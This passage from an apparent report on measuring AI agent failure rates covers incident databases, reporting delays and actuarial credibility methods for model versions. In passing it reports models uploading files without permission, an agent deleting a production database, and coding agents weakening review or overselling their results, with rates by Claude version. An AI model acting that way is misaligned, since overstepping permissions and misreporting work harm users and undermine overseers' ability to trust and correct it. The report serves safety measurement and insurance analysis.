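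The zero left out some of what happened in its own period. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the earliest dated from October and another from January. In both months, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. The zero could still be correct, since OpenAI may have rated the uploads below its highest level, or they may have happened outside the monitored use. But the company told Fried and Sabin that it had previously lacked sufficient security controls to catch incidents of this kind.

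The bound of 0.3 per million covers only failures that the monitor could recognise when OpenAI's staff used the models for ordinary coding work over those five months. The log pools the model versions they used, so there is no separate bound for any one version. The bound also doesn't cover cybersecurity tests, outside customers or models trained later. An insurer could use it as evidence that the most serious failures were rare in one well-monitored workplace, if the insurer allows generously for missed cases.

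### Comparing models within a log

The public sessions that Transluce studied cover several versions of Claude Opus, and the newer versions were not consistently safer. Opus 4.6 weakened review in 16.0% of sessions, compared with 6.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Their overselling rates were almost identical, at 34.5% for Opus 4.6 and 34.3% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7's overselling rate was much lower, at 17.4%, but that figure comes from just 46 sessions and has a 95% interval of about 9% to 31%.

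Transluce warns that such comparisons are unreliable because people used the models for different tasks. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page likewise describes the dataset as observational, with only one system answering each prompt, so no two models faced the same request from the same user in the same code.

A simple example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose both Opus versions weaken review in 30% of sessions that have strict review rules and in 3% of other sessions. If 11% of Opus 4.5's sessions and 48% of Opus 4.6's have strict rules, the overall rates are

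- Opus 4.5: 0.11 × 30% + 0.89 × 3% = 6.0%
- Opus 4.6: 0.48 × 30% + 0.52 × 3% = 16.0%

These match the observed rates exactly, even though the two models in the example behave identically. The shares are invented, but users with strict rules can clearly have a large effect, since one such user accounted for 41 severe cases.

The judge can also add bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using the same sensitivity and specificity estimates for several models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. If a newer model writes more persuasive reports, the judge may miss more of its overselling, and the model will appear to have improved.

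Statistical adjustment for the type of user and task can remove part of the first problem, but only for differences that the log records. When a firm changes models, a better option is to assign each incoming task at random to the old or new version for a few weeks, with the same tools and permissions, and have people label a sample of sessions from each. Data loss is too rare to compare the versions this way, but differences in behaviours that occur in several per cent of sessions would show within days.

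## Can public incident reports be turned into failure rates?

Most logs of agents at work are private, so insurers, regulators and outside researchers often have to rely on incidents that become public. Two large databases collect these incidents. Both help show what can go wrong, but neither records how much people used the systems involved.

### How the two main databases work

Contributors submit news articles, legal filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide which ones describe an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and file all reports of one event under a single incident number. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these people submit articles they happen to come across. By late 2026, incident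 numbers had passed 1,780, according to the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page.

The OECD's monitor depends mostly on software. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system finds about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps between 10 and 30. In November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database.

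Much of that difference comes from the method. Mengesha and colleagues found that 37% of the monitor's entries were hazards. News coverage of one incident can continue for months or years, but the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A language model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones and merges any that match, but duplicates remain.

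Comparing one year with another is also risky. The OECD changed how it classifies events in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since. At the AI Incident Database, the number of incidents added depends partly on what the editors are researching. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new incident IDs from August to October 2025, and a later *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covered 148 from May to July 2026. Atherton warns in the later roundup against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about an election there and worked backwards through older local coverage. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Additions like these also change the totals for past years, as Our World in Data cautions in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence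 incidents and controversies* (2025).

### Three factors behind every count

Even a database with no duplicates and a steady method would not show a failure rate directly. The expected number of reports is

reported count = exposure × failure rate × chance of being reported.

The number of incident reports can rise because people use AI more, because AI fails more often, or because journalists and editors record a larger share of the failures. Suppose reports about a coding agent double from 20 to 40 in a year. The table shows two of the many possible explanations.

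| | Sessions | Failures per million sessions | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| Second year, if the agent is safer | 400 million | 4 | 2.5% | 40 |
| Second year, if the agent is more dangerous | 100 million | 25 | 1.6% | 40 |

The failure rate falls by 60% in one case and rises by 150% in the other. Anyone who knew the number of sessions could tell the two cases apart, but would also need the share of failures reported to calculate either rate.

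The share of AI harms that reach a public incident database is probably tiny for most kinds of failure. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, record it and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, which must fit its definition of an incident. If half the harms that reached each step passed it, only one in 64 would reach the database. The share also varies by type of harm. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user may spread within hours, while a credit model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news.

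Comparisons over time would stay mostly accurate if the share of failures captured in reports were constant. For example, if editors always captured 2% of failures, dividing reports by sessions would give a rate 50 times too low, but the trend would be right. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument when they recommend estimating trends instead of absolute rates. The argument fails if the press loses interest in a familiar kind of failure, or if a famous case makes reporters look for more like it.

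### A test against mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where a public incident database can be checked against better records. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the state's records with the AI Incident Database. They found 75 self-driving incidents in the database, covered by 565 reports, over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. The database had no self-driving incidents in 57% of those months.

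Abraham and colleagues borrowed their approach from public health, where officials must often judge an epidemic from late and incomplete data. They defined six phases for a type of incident, ranging from no known occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They used simple rules to assign each month to a phase, based on how high the incident count was and whether it was rising. They applied the same rules to the state's collision counts and checked whether the phases matched.

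The phases matched in only 15.3% of the 85 months compared. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, adjusts for this:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The phases could not match in 46 of the months, because the database had no incidents in those months while California had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

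The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Differences in scope explain some of the mismatch. The state counts every collision by a test car in California, while the 75 incidents include events elsewhere and some that were not crashes, such as one involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. These differences make the comparison harsh on the database, but it is still a fair way to test whether the database's counts can be used as a measure of crash risk.

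News coverage can rise while crashes fall. In October 2023 Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions in the state record fell to almost zero. In the AI Incident Database, the average monthly count of self-driving incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The rise was small enough to be due to chance, but the count showed no sign of the suspension's effect.

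California's mileage figures made it possible to calculate a rate for part of the period. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database gained 39 incidents while cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate seemed to fall over time while the raw count stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflected increased driving rather than increased danger. The evidence is weak, because the trend could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.27) and some of the incidents happened outside California.

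### Expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical analysis of a database is not enough, and that experts who know the technology should interpret the data. They tried this by excluding Tesla incidents, because a human driver was supervising the car, and reading the remaining reports for signs of change. Three events stood out: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the first one involving Cruise in June 2022, and the accident that led Cruise to stop operating in October 2023. The last two roughly marked the start and end of the riskiest period in the state's data.

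This shows that a careful reader can learn more from reading the reports than from counting them. It is a limited test of expert judgement, because the readers already had the state's data and knew how the industry had developed. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in driving. They acknowledge that their method found changes in deployment, not in risk. The assumption that safety rarely declines is more doubtful for AI agents, because insurers want to find out whether a new version is safer than the last.

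Their other case study covers deepfakes, which have no official record for comparison. The database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub as a proxy for exposure, giving older stars less weight. They also adjusted for how often people searched for "deepfake" on Google. Raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

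The jump persisted when Abraham and colleagues varied the settings of the analysis, so it is a stable feature of the data, but it is much less clear what it measures. Stars reflect programmers' interest in a tool, not the number of deepfakes people make with it, and the researchers accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools. They add that knowing the phase is of little use unless someone can act on it. Regulators can act on robotaxis by contacting the company that runs them, but nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of anonymous users have already copied.

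### Reports that arrive too late

Self-driving incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. The firm in the earlier examples replaces its model every two months. If its agent destroyed a database one month after the firm adopted a version, and the report took 170 days, the firm would by then be using that version's third successor.

A few very late reports raise this average. The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of only about 17 days, but 31% of its delays exceed 60 days and 12% exceed a year. If incidents are spread evenly over a version's 60 days, only about 54% of the eventual reports will have appeared by the day the firm retires it. Other harms may surface faster. The median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Failures inside a company can take much longer to surface. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model had uploaded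 files without permission the previous October.

Insurers have long faced the same problem, because customers often file claims well after an accident. Actuaries arrange past claims in a triangle that shows how each year's total grew as late claims arrived. The same method works for versions of an AI model. Suppose an insurer's customers use each of three successive versions for two months and run 4 million tasks on each. The table shows how many data losses the customers have reported so far.

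| Version | 2 months after release | 4 months after release | 6 months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| B | 15 | 24 | not yet known |
| C | 4 | not yet known | not yet known |

The chain-ladder method assumes that reports on new versions will grow at the same pace as reports on old ones:

- Growth from 2 to 4 months: (16 + 24) / (10 + 15) = 1.6
- Growth from 4 to 6 months: 20 / 16 = 1.25
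- Final count for B: 24 × 1.25 = 30
- Final count for C: 4 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 8

This treats the count at six months as final. Version C's estimated failure rate rises from one to two per million tasks. However, the estimate depends heavily on four early reports. If customers had reported nothing about version C, the chain-ladder method would predict no future reports.

The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method adds an estimate made before any reports arrive. Suppose the insurer expected version C to fail five times per million tasks, or 20 times in total. The growth factors imply that half of all reports arrive in the first two months, because 1/(1.6 × 1.25) = 0.5. The insurer keeps the four reports it has and fills in the missing half from its prior estimate:

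4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14.

With no reports, the estimate would still be 10. The result of 14 is also halfway between the chain-ladder estimate of 8 and the prior of 20. The weight on the chain-ladder estimate grows as more reports arrive. Van Oirbeek and Verdonck (2026), in *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving*, treat the two methods as versions of one estimator that differ in how much weight they give the prior.

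That trust can make prediction intervals misleading. In simulations by Van Oirbeek and Verdonck, a correct prior made the prediction interval about half as wide as the chain-ladder interval, but a 20% error in the prior reduced the interval's coverage by 25 to 50 percentage points. An interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time would contain it only about 45% to 70% of the time, and more data would not fix this. A 20% error in the prior would be unsurprising for a new AI model.

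Both methods also fail if the pace of reporting changes, for example because editors spend a month adding old cases. They estimate only the reports that are still to come, so if 98% of failures never become public, even a perfect correction for delay leaves out that 98%.

### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues try to make incident data more useful by starting from a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. The firm worried about its data might ask, "Among coding-agent sessions with write access to a production database, how many delete data without permission each month?" This wording makes clear that the right measure of exposure is the number of sessions with that access, not the total number of sessions.

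The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, preferring direct measurements from an authoritative source, then combinations of indirect measures, then a range suggested by experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The conclusion is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

In their main example, they asked in how many conversations each year a US user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six entries described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader reports. Two of the broader reports accounted for nearly all of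 the estimated harms. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and broad reports, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The apparent increase is nearly tenfold in the OECD's monitor, sixfold in the other database, and threefold after cleaning. None of these figures is adjusted for growth in chatbot use.

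For a better estimate, they used published figures on chatbot use and OpenAI's own data. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also reported how often its models respond badly in difficult conversations of this kind. Applying these figures to all chatbots gave the following estimates.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
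| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so the rate fell. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they gave it a probability of 59%. They gave 32% to no clear classification and 10% to a rising rate combined with steady or growing use.

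The falling rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. The estimated number of conversations is a factor in both the harm and exposure estimates, so it largely cancels out. The rate is therefore roughly an average of the shares of bad responses derived from OpenAI's data, which were about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. If other companies' chatbots improved less, the true rate fell less. The incident databases hardly affected the result. They contain two harms for 2024, compared with an estimated 2.4 million, although most of the conversations in that estimate probably did not lead to an injury that a journalist could report.

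The method lets researchers leave a trend unclassified, which is valuable. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't reveal how often they try and failed attempts go unreported. Abraham and colleagues had used much the same incident data to assign deepfakes a definite phase. Leaving the trend unclassified seems safer when the question is about the rate of harm.

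### Is AI becoming safer per use?

Trout and colleagues, whose report on insuring AI agents was discussed earlier, tried to estimate how the failure rate of frontier AI as a whole has changed. They built one index of incidents and another of usage, setting the 2023 value of each data series to 1 where possible and averaging the series. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%. They suggest that the technology has become more reliable, but stress that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

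The incident index combines four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database about generative or frontier AI
- lawsuits about the same technology, 173 of them from 2023 to 2025
- OpenAI's figures on content it moderated, complaints it received and child-safety reports it made
- Anthropic's figures on accounts it banned and child-safety reports it made

The usage index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Company spending counts double because most of the other measures reflect consumer use.

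To check that no single series was responsible for the result, Trout and colleagues removed each series in turn, then every possible pair. With one series removed, the 2025 ratio was 11% to 31% of its 2023 value. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. It rose sharply in the one without the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which they attribute partly to missing data for 2023, since only the two developers' own figures remained.

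These checks can't detect a bias that affects most of the series at once. The ratio of reports to usage equals the failure rate multiplied by the chance that a failure is reported. If that chance fell by 80%, the ratio would fall by 80% even if AI were no safer. The chance could easily have fallen for the public series, because usage grew 19-fold in two years and the number of journalists, volunteer editors and courts did not. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database is growing as AI becomes routine and individual failures attract less coverage.

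Developers' own figures should suffer less from this problem, because automated detection can grow along with use. The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement than the full index, which fell by an average of 56% a year. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. Trout and colleagues point out that better detection may have hidden some of the improvement at OpenAI, so we can't tell from these figures how much safer the models became.

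The index also mixes different kinds of events. A banned account usually reflects a user's misconduct, a lawsuit is an allegation, and some moderation prevents harm before it occurs. A shift toward easier uses could lower the ratio even if the failure rate for each kind of task stayed the same. Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and call the result directional, not definitive. The result supports the claim that public signs of trouble grew more slowly than use, but doesn't establish that AI became safer per use. It also offers almost no evidence about coding agents, which make up an unknown part of both indexes.

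The OECD makes a similar comparison, noting that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator is the amount of AI news, which could grow because of product launches or share prices. Forecasts fitted to database counts have the same weakness because they predict future reports, not failure rates.

### What developers publish

Developers sometimes disclose incidents that the press would not have found. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Such accounts can explain a failure in far more detail than a news article. But 19 cases don't give a failure rate without a measure of exposure. The list may also pool several models, including some that OpenAI never released.

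The published cases are also a selected subset of all incidents. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, most with no known harm outside the company. If 10,000 of these were OpenAI's, the 19 published cases would be about 0.2% of them. The two figures may be based on quite different definitions of an incident, so this only illustrates how much a publication threshold can affect the number of published cases.

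Public incident records often don't identify the model. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers are known or suspected to have used AI, names the model in only 119 of 289 cases. Most titles in the AI Incident Database's batch from May to July 2026 name no AI product, and many mention only an AI-generated video or image. Even an entry that names ChatGPT can't be matched to a model version without more information, because ChatGPT has run on many versions.

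### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the current rules are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed them as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to be reported to national authorities. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither the national authorities nor the AI Office must combine or publish the reports.

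An amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Reports about those systems are therefore unlikely to provide much data before those dates. The postponement does not apply to general-purpose models.

California's SB 53 requires only a handful of frontier developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and cases in which they lose control of a model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similarly narrow duties from 2027. Neither law requires the reports to be public. The deletion of a company's database, as happened at PocketOS, would probably fall outside both laws. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required incident reports specifically for AI.

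To be useful for estimating failure rates, a reporting system would need four pieces of information.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version | Links the incident to the right model |
| Configuration | Helps separate the model's effect from that of its tools, permissions and safeguards |
| Date of the event | Keeps late reports from counting against a newer version |
| Exposure | Provides the denominator |

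The person reporting an incident can supply the version, configuration and date, but exposure has to come from another source because it includes the sessions in which nothing went wrong. California solved this for self-driving cars by requiring companies to report their miles as well as their collisions. AI developers could do the same by publishing monthly session counts for each version, without revealing what customers typed.

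## How does credibility theory combine a new version's record with older ones?

Even with perfect reporting, a new version starts with no record of its own. Insurers have faced the same problem for more than a century, because many customers have too few accidents to estimate their true risk from. Insurers use credibility theory to combine a customer's short record with the experience of other customers.

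### The machine shop and the driver

Whitney's *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918) considers a machine shop that wants insurance against injuries to its workers. The insurer knows the average accident rate of all machine shops and this shop's own rate, and the two usually differ. The insurer can rely almost entirely on the shop's own record if the shop is very large, but has to rely mostly on the average if it is small. Whitney saw that the weight given to the shop's record should also depend on how much the danger varies from shop to shop. If all machine shops were equally dangerous, any difference between their records would be luck, and the insurer should charge them all the same rate.

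Ignoring this leads to absurd prices. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (Van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026) describes the problem in group life insurance, where between 0.01% and 1% of working people die in a year. A small group with no deaths looks like one of the safest, and a single death can move it from the best risk class to the worst. Bichsel's *Experience Rating in Subsets of Risks* describes the general difficulty, which also applies to versions of an AI model: the subsets are too small to rate on their own experience, yet they differ from one another.

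Actuaries handle this with a weighted average:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × outside estimate.

Z is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1. The outside estimate, such as the average for all machine shops, is called the complement of credibility.

Z can be very small, as it is for a single driver's record. Bailey and Simon estimated it from Canadian insurance records in *An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience of a Single Private Passenger Car* (1959). Drivers in the largest class averaged 0.087 claims a year. Those with at least one year free of claims went on to have 4.6% fewer claims than the class average. Their own record was zero claims, so the weighted average reduces to (1 − Z) times the class average. Z is therefore 0.046, and the class average gets over 95% of the weight.

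### The 1,082-claim rule

The older way of choosing Z is limited fluctuation credibility, which dates from 1914. It sets a number of claims at which a record receives full weight, so that Z = 1. According to Longley-Cook's *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (1962), a common standard was that the claim count should have a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its expected value. The relative error of a count is about 1/√N, as before, and 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The standard is therefore

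1.645/√N = 0.05

N = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

A record with fewer claims gets partial weight. Multiplying the record by Z also multiplies its chance fluctuations by Z, so the largest weight that keeps them within 5% is

Z = √(N/1,082).

Both percentages are arbitrary. Longley-Cook's table of standards ranges from 271 to 10,623 claims, depending on the margin and the probability. At five data losses per million tasks, the firm in the earlier examples would need about 30 years to record 1,082 losses.

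The rule gives the old rate all the weight that it doesn't give the new version's record, even if the old rate was a guess. *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors* (Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay, 2021) traces this to a hidden assumption that the old rate contains no error. Longley-Cook had already noticed that a class of insurance with few recent claims usually had few earlier ones as well, which makes its old rate unreliable too.

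Baron and colleagues propose limiting the fluctuations of both sources. Sometimes no value of Z satisfies both limits, which means the data are insufficient for an estimate of the required precision. They expect this when an insurer covers a totally new type of event. The first insurers of AI agents may often be in that position, with a short record for the new version and only a guess to combine it with.

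### Bühlmann's estimate

In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1965, printed 1967), Bühlmann chose Z to make the estimate as accurate as possible on average. His derivation works for model versions as well as for policyholders.

Suppose that true failure rates vary from version to version, with mean m and variance τ². The firm watches a version with true rate μ for n periods and calculates its average observed rate, X̄. Chance makes X̄ differ from μ with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the average variance within a version. The firm wants the formula a + bX̄ that comes closest to μ. Its mean squared error is

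E[(a + bX̄ − μ)²] = b²σ²/n + (1 − b)²τ² + (a − (1 − b)m)².

Choosing a = (1 − b)m removes the last term. In the other two, a high b brings in noise from the version's own record, and a low b brings in bias from the group mean. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) = n/(n + k), where k = σ²/τ².

This b is the credibility weight Z, and the estimate is ZX̄ + (1 − Z)m. Bühlmann did not assume any particular distribution for the failures or for the true rates, so the estimate is only guaranteed to be the best linear one. If the firm knew the distributions, a more complicated formula might do better.

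In 1970 Bühlmann and Straub extended the result to units with different amounts of exposure. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, describes their formula as the textbook standard of the past half century:

Z = E/(E + K), where K = average within-unit variance / between-unit variance.

| Term | Meaning when the units are model versions |
|---|---|
| E | The new version's exposure so far, such as 100,000 tasks |
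| Within-unit variance | How much one version's observed rate varies by chance, measured for a single unit of exposure |
| Between-unit variance | How much true failure rates differ from one version to another |
| K | The exposure at which the version's own record gets half the weight |
| Group mean | The average failure rate of the older versions, used as the complement |

### A new version with three failures

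Suppose a firm's older versions averaged 20 failures per million tasks, for some milder failure than losing data. Their true rates had a standard deviation of 20 per million as well. Under the Poisson model, the within-version variance for one task is simply the average rate, 0.00002. The between-version variance is 0.00002², which gives

K = 0.00002/0.00002² = 50,000 tasks.

A new version then has three failures in its first 100,000 tasks, or 30 per million. Its weight and estimated rate are

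Z = 100,000/(100,000 + 50,000) = 2/3

2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 20 = 26.7 per million.

With no failures, the estimate would be 1/3 × 20, or 6.7 per million.

The same answers come from Bayesian updating if the prior is a gamma distribution, a common choice because it excludes negative rates and combines easily with Poisson counts. After N failures in x tasks, the posterior mean in this example is

(1 + N)/(50,000 + x).

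The older versions therefore carry the same weight as a record of 50,000 tasks with one failure, no matter how many millions of tasks they completed. Their records establish the average failure rate of past versions very precisely, but the new version's rate could still be far from that average.

With three failures, the posterior's 95% interval runs from about 7 to 58 per million, compared with 6 to 88 from the version's own record alone. With no failures, the posterior's 95% upper bound is 20 per million, compared with 30 from the rule of three. Averaged over many new versions, the mean squared error (in failures per million, squared) is 400 for the old mean alone, 200 for the new record alone and 133 for the combination.

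Limited fluctuation gives a very different answer. Three failures give a weight of √(3/1,082), or about 5%, so the estimate moves only from 20 to 20.5. If the firm sets Z from the number of failures it has observed, a version with no failures gets no weight, even after ten million tasks.

A comparison on real claims also favours a model that measures the differences between units. JuliaActuary's *Bayesian vs Limited Fluctuation Experience Analysis* uses two years of car insurance data, grouped by make and model, to predict claims in the third year. A Bayesian model that drew the groups' estimates toward a common mean had about 16% less total absolute error than the limited fluctuation estimates. One version of limited fluctuation came closer to the total number of claims across all cars, but only because its errors happened to cancel out.

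### How much are older versions worth?

The example generalises. The coefficient of variation, CV, is the standard deviation of true rates between versions divided by their mean. Under the Poisson model, K = m/τ² = 1/(m × CV²), so

Z = mE/(mE + 1/CV²).

Here mE is the number of failures the firm would expect from an average version in the time observed. The new version's data get half the weight once mE reaches 1/CV². The table applies this rule to a mean rate of 20 failures per million tasks and a volume of 20,000 tasks a day.

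| CV between versions | Expected failures for half weight | Tasks needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 800,000 | 40 days |
| 0.5 | 4 | 200,000 | 10 days |
| 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 2.5 days |
| 2 | 0.25 | 12,500 | 15 hours |

The more failure rates differ between versions, the less the old records help. If rates typically vary by a quarter of their mean, older experience should get most of the weight for over half of a two-month release cycle. If they vary by twice their mean, older experience hardly matters after the first day. Getting half the weight doesn't make the new record precise. The rate of a version with one expected failure is still very uncertain, but the older versions provide even less information about it.

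The wait is proportionally longer for rarer failures. The firm's older models, described earlier in this report, lost data between 3 and 12 times per million tasks. A mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 would roughly fit that range, giving a CV of 0.5. The new version would then need about 670,000 tasks, or 33 days, before its own record gets half the weight.

Whitney reached essentially the same result in 1918, with Z = Pn/(Pn + K), where Pn is the expected number of accidents and K is almost exactly 1/CV² for rare accidents. Under the same formula, the Canadian drivers' weight of 0.046 after 0.087 expected claims implies a 1/CV² of about 1.8 and a CV of about 0.75. A driver's own record would get half the weight after about 21 years if the risk stayed constant.

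Bailey and Simon also found direct evidence that the spread matters. Relative to the claim rate, three claim-free years had much less credibility in the four more narrowly defined classes than in the broad first class. The drivers in those four classes were more alike, so the class average already predicted each driver's claims better.

### Estimating K from past versions

The firm can't observe the spread of true rates directly, and for a long time actuaries guessed it. Whitney's committee tried several formulas for the spread and compared the resulting rates with underwriters' judgement. Bühlmann remarked in 1965 that nobody had yet tackled estimating the two variances. According to Morris, actuaries now usually use the method of moments, which matches the variances in the formula to those in past data.

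The idea is to measure how much past versions' counts varied and subtract the part that chance would produce anyway. Suppose five past versions each completed 1.2 million tasks and lost data 4, 6, 14, 5 and 11 times. The mean is 8 and the sample variance is 18.5. Under the Poisson model, chance accounts for a variance of 8, which leaves 10.5 for real differences between versions. This gives

CV² = 10.5/8² = 0.164

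1/CV² = 6.1 expected failures

K = 6.1/(8/1.2 million) ≈ 910,000 tasks.

That result depends heavily on one or two versions, so it is less precise than it looks. The table shows what the results would be if the firm had never used the worst versions. The last column gives the estimate for a new version that loses data 20 times in 1.2 million tasks, an observed rate of 16.7 per million.

| Past counts used | Estimated K | Z after 1.2 million tasks | Estimated rate per million |
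|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 14, 5, 11 | 0.91 million | 57% | 12.3 |
| 4, 6, 5, 11 | 2.5 million | 33% | 9.1 |
| 4, 6, 5 | Infinite | 0% | 4.2 |

In the last row, the three counts vary less than we would expect from chance alone. The estimated between-version variance is therefore negative, so actuaries set it to zero, and the formula treats all versions as identical. The firm would then estimate a rate of 4.2 per million for a model that has just lost data 20 times. Even if the true spread were the one in the first row, data from five versions would give an estimate of zero or less about one time in five. A firm with so few versions should at least try several plausible values of K. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this systematically by treating the spread as uncertain too.

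The Poisson assumption can also make K very inaccurate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied the Bühlmann-Straub formula to 648 crashes over about 116 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving cars in four US cities. The weights ran from 0.12 in Austin to 0.46 in Phoenix, which implies a K of about 56 million miles. If the crashes had followed the Poisson model, the same totals would give a K of about 0.7 million miles and a weight above 0.9 in every city.

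The gap arises because Jang measured how much crash rates varied within each city, across quarters and software versions, and found far more variation than the Poisson model allows. Some of it may come from the mileage figures, which Jang had to interpolate from Waymo's published totals. But AI agents' failure rates probably really do vary more than the model allows, because their failures come in clusters. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that when a widely used model fails, every insured firm that depends on it can have a claim at the same time. An insurer that treats such claims as independent will set K too low and trust a new version's record too much.

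A single K may not suit every user either. Morris calculated K for 96 American insurers of commercial vehicles and found that it was about 90 times larger for the biggest third of companies than for the smallest third. A typical small company's record got a weight of 0.16 with one K for all companies, but 0.85 with a K estimated from small companies alone. When checked against later data, the common K had given small companies' own records too little weight. An insurer of AI agents could make the same mistake if it applied a K estimated from its largest customers to a firm with a few dozen agents.

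### Choosing the complement

The outside estimate matters most when the new version has little exposure. On the day of release, Z, the weight on the version's own record, is zero, so the combined estimate equals the outside one. The obvious candidates for the outside estimate are the failure rate of the version's predecessor, the mean rate for its family, the mean rate for all models, and the failure rate of the people who used to do the work.

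K depends on this choice. In general, the between-version variance in the formula should be the mean squared gap between the complement and the new version's true rate. Take the version with 100,000 tasks again, and suppose that new versions typically land within about 10 failures per million of their predecessor. If the predecessor ran for 1.2 million tasks, its own record adds a little noise, and the mean squared gap is

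10² + 20/1.2 ≈ 117.

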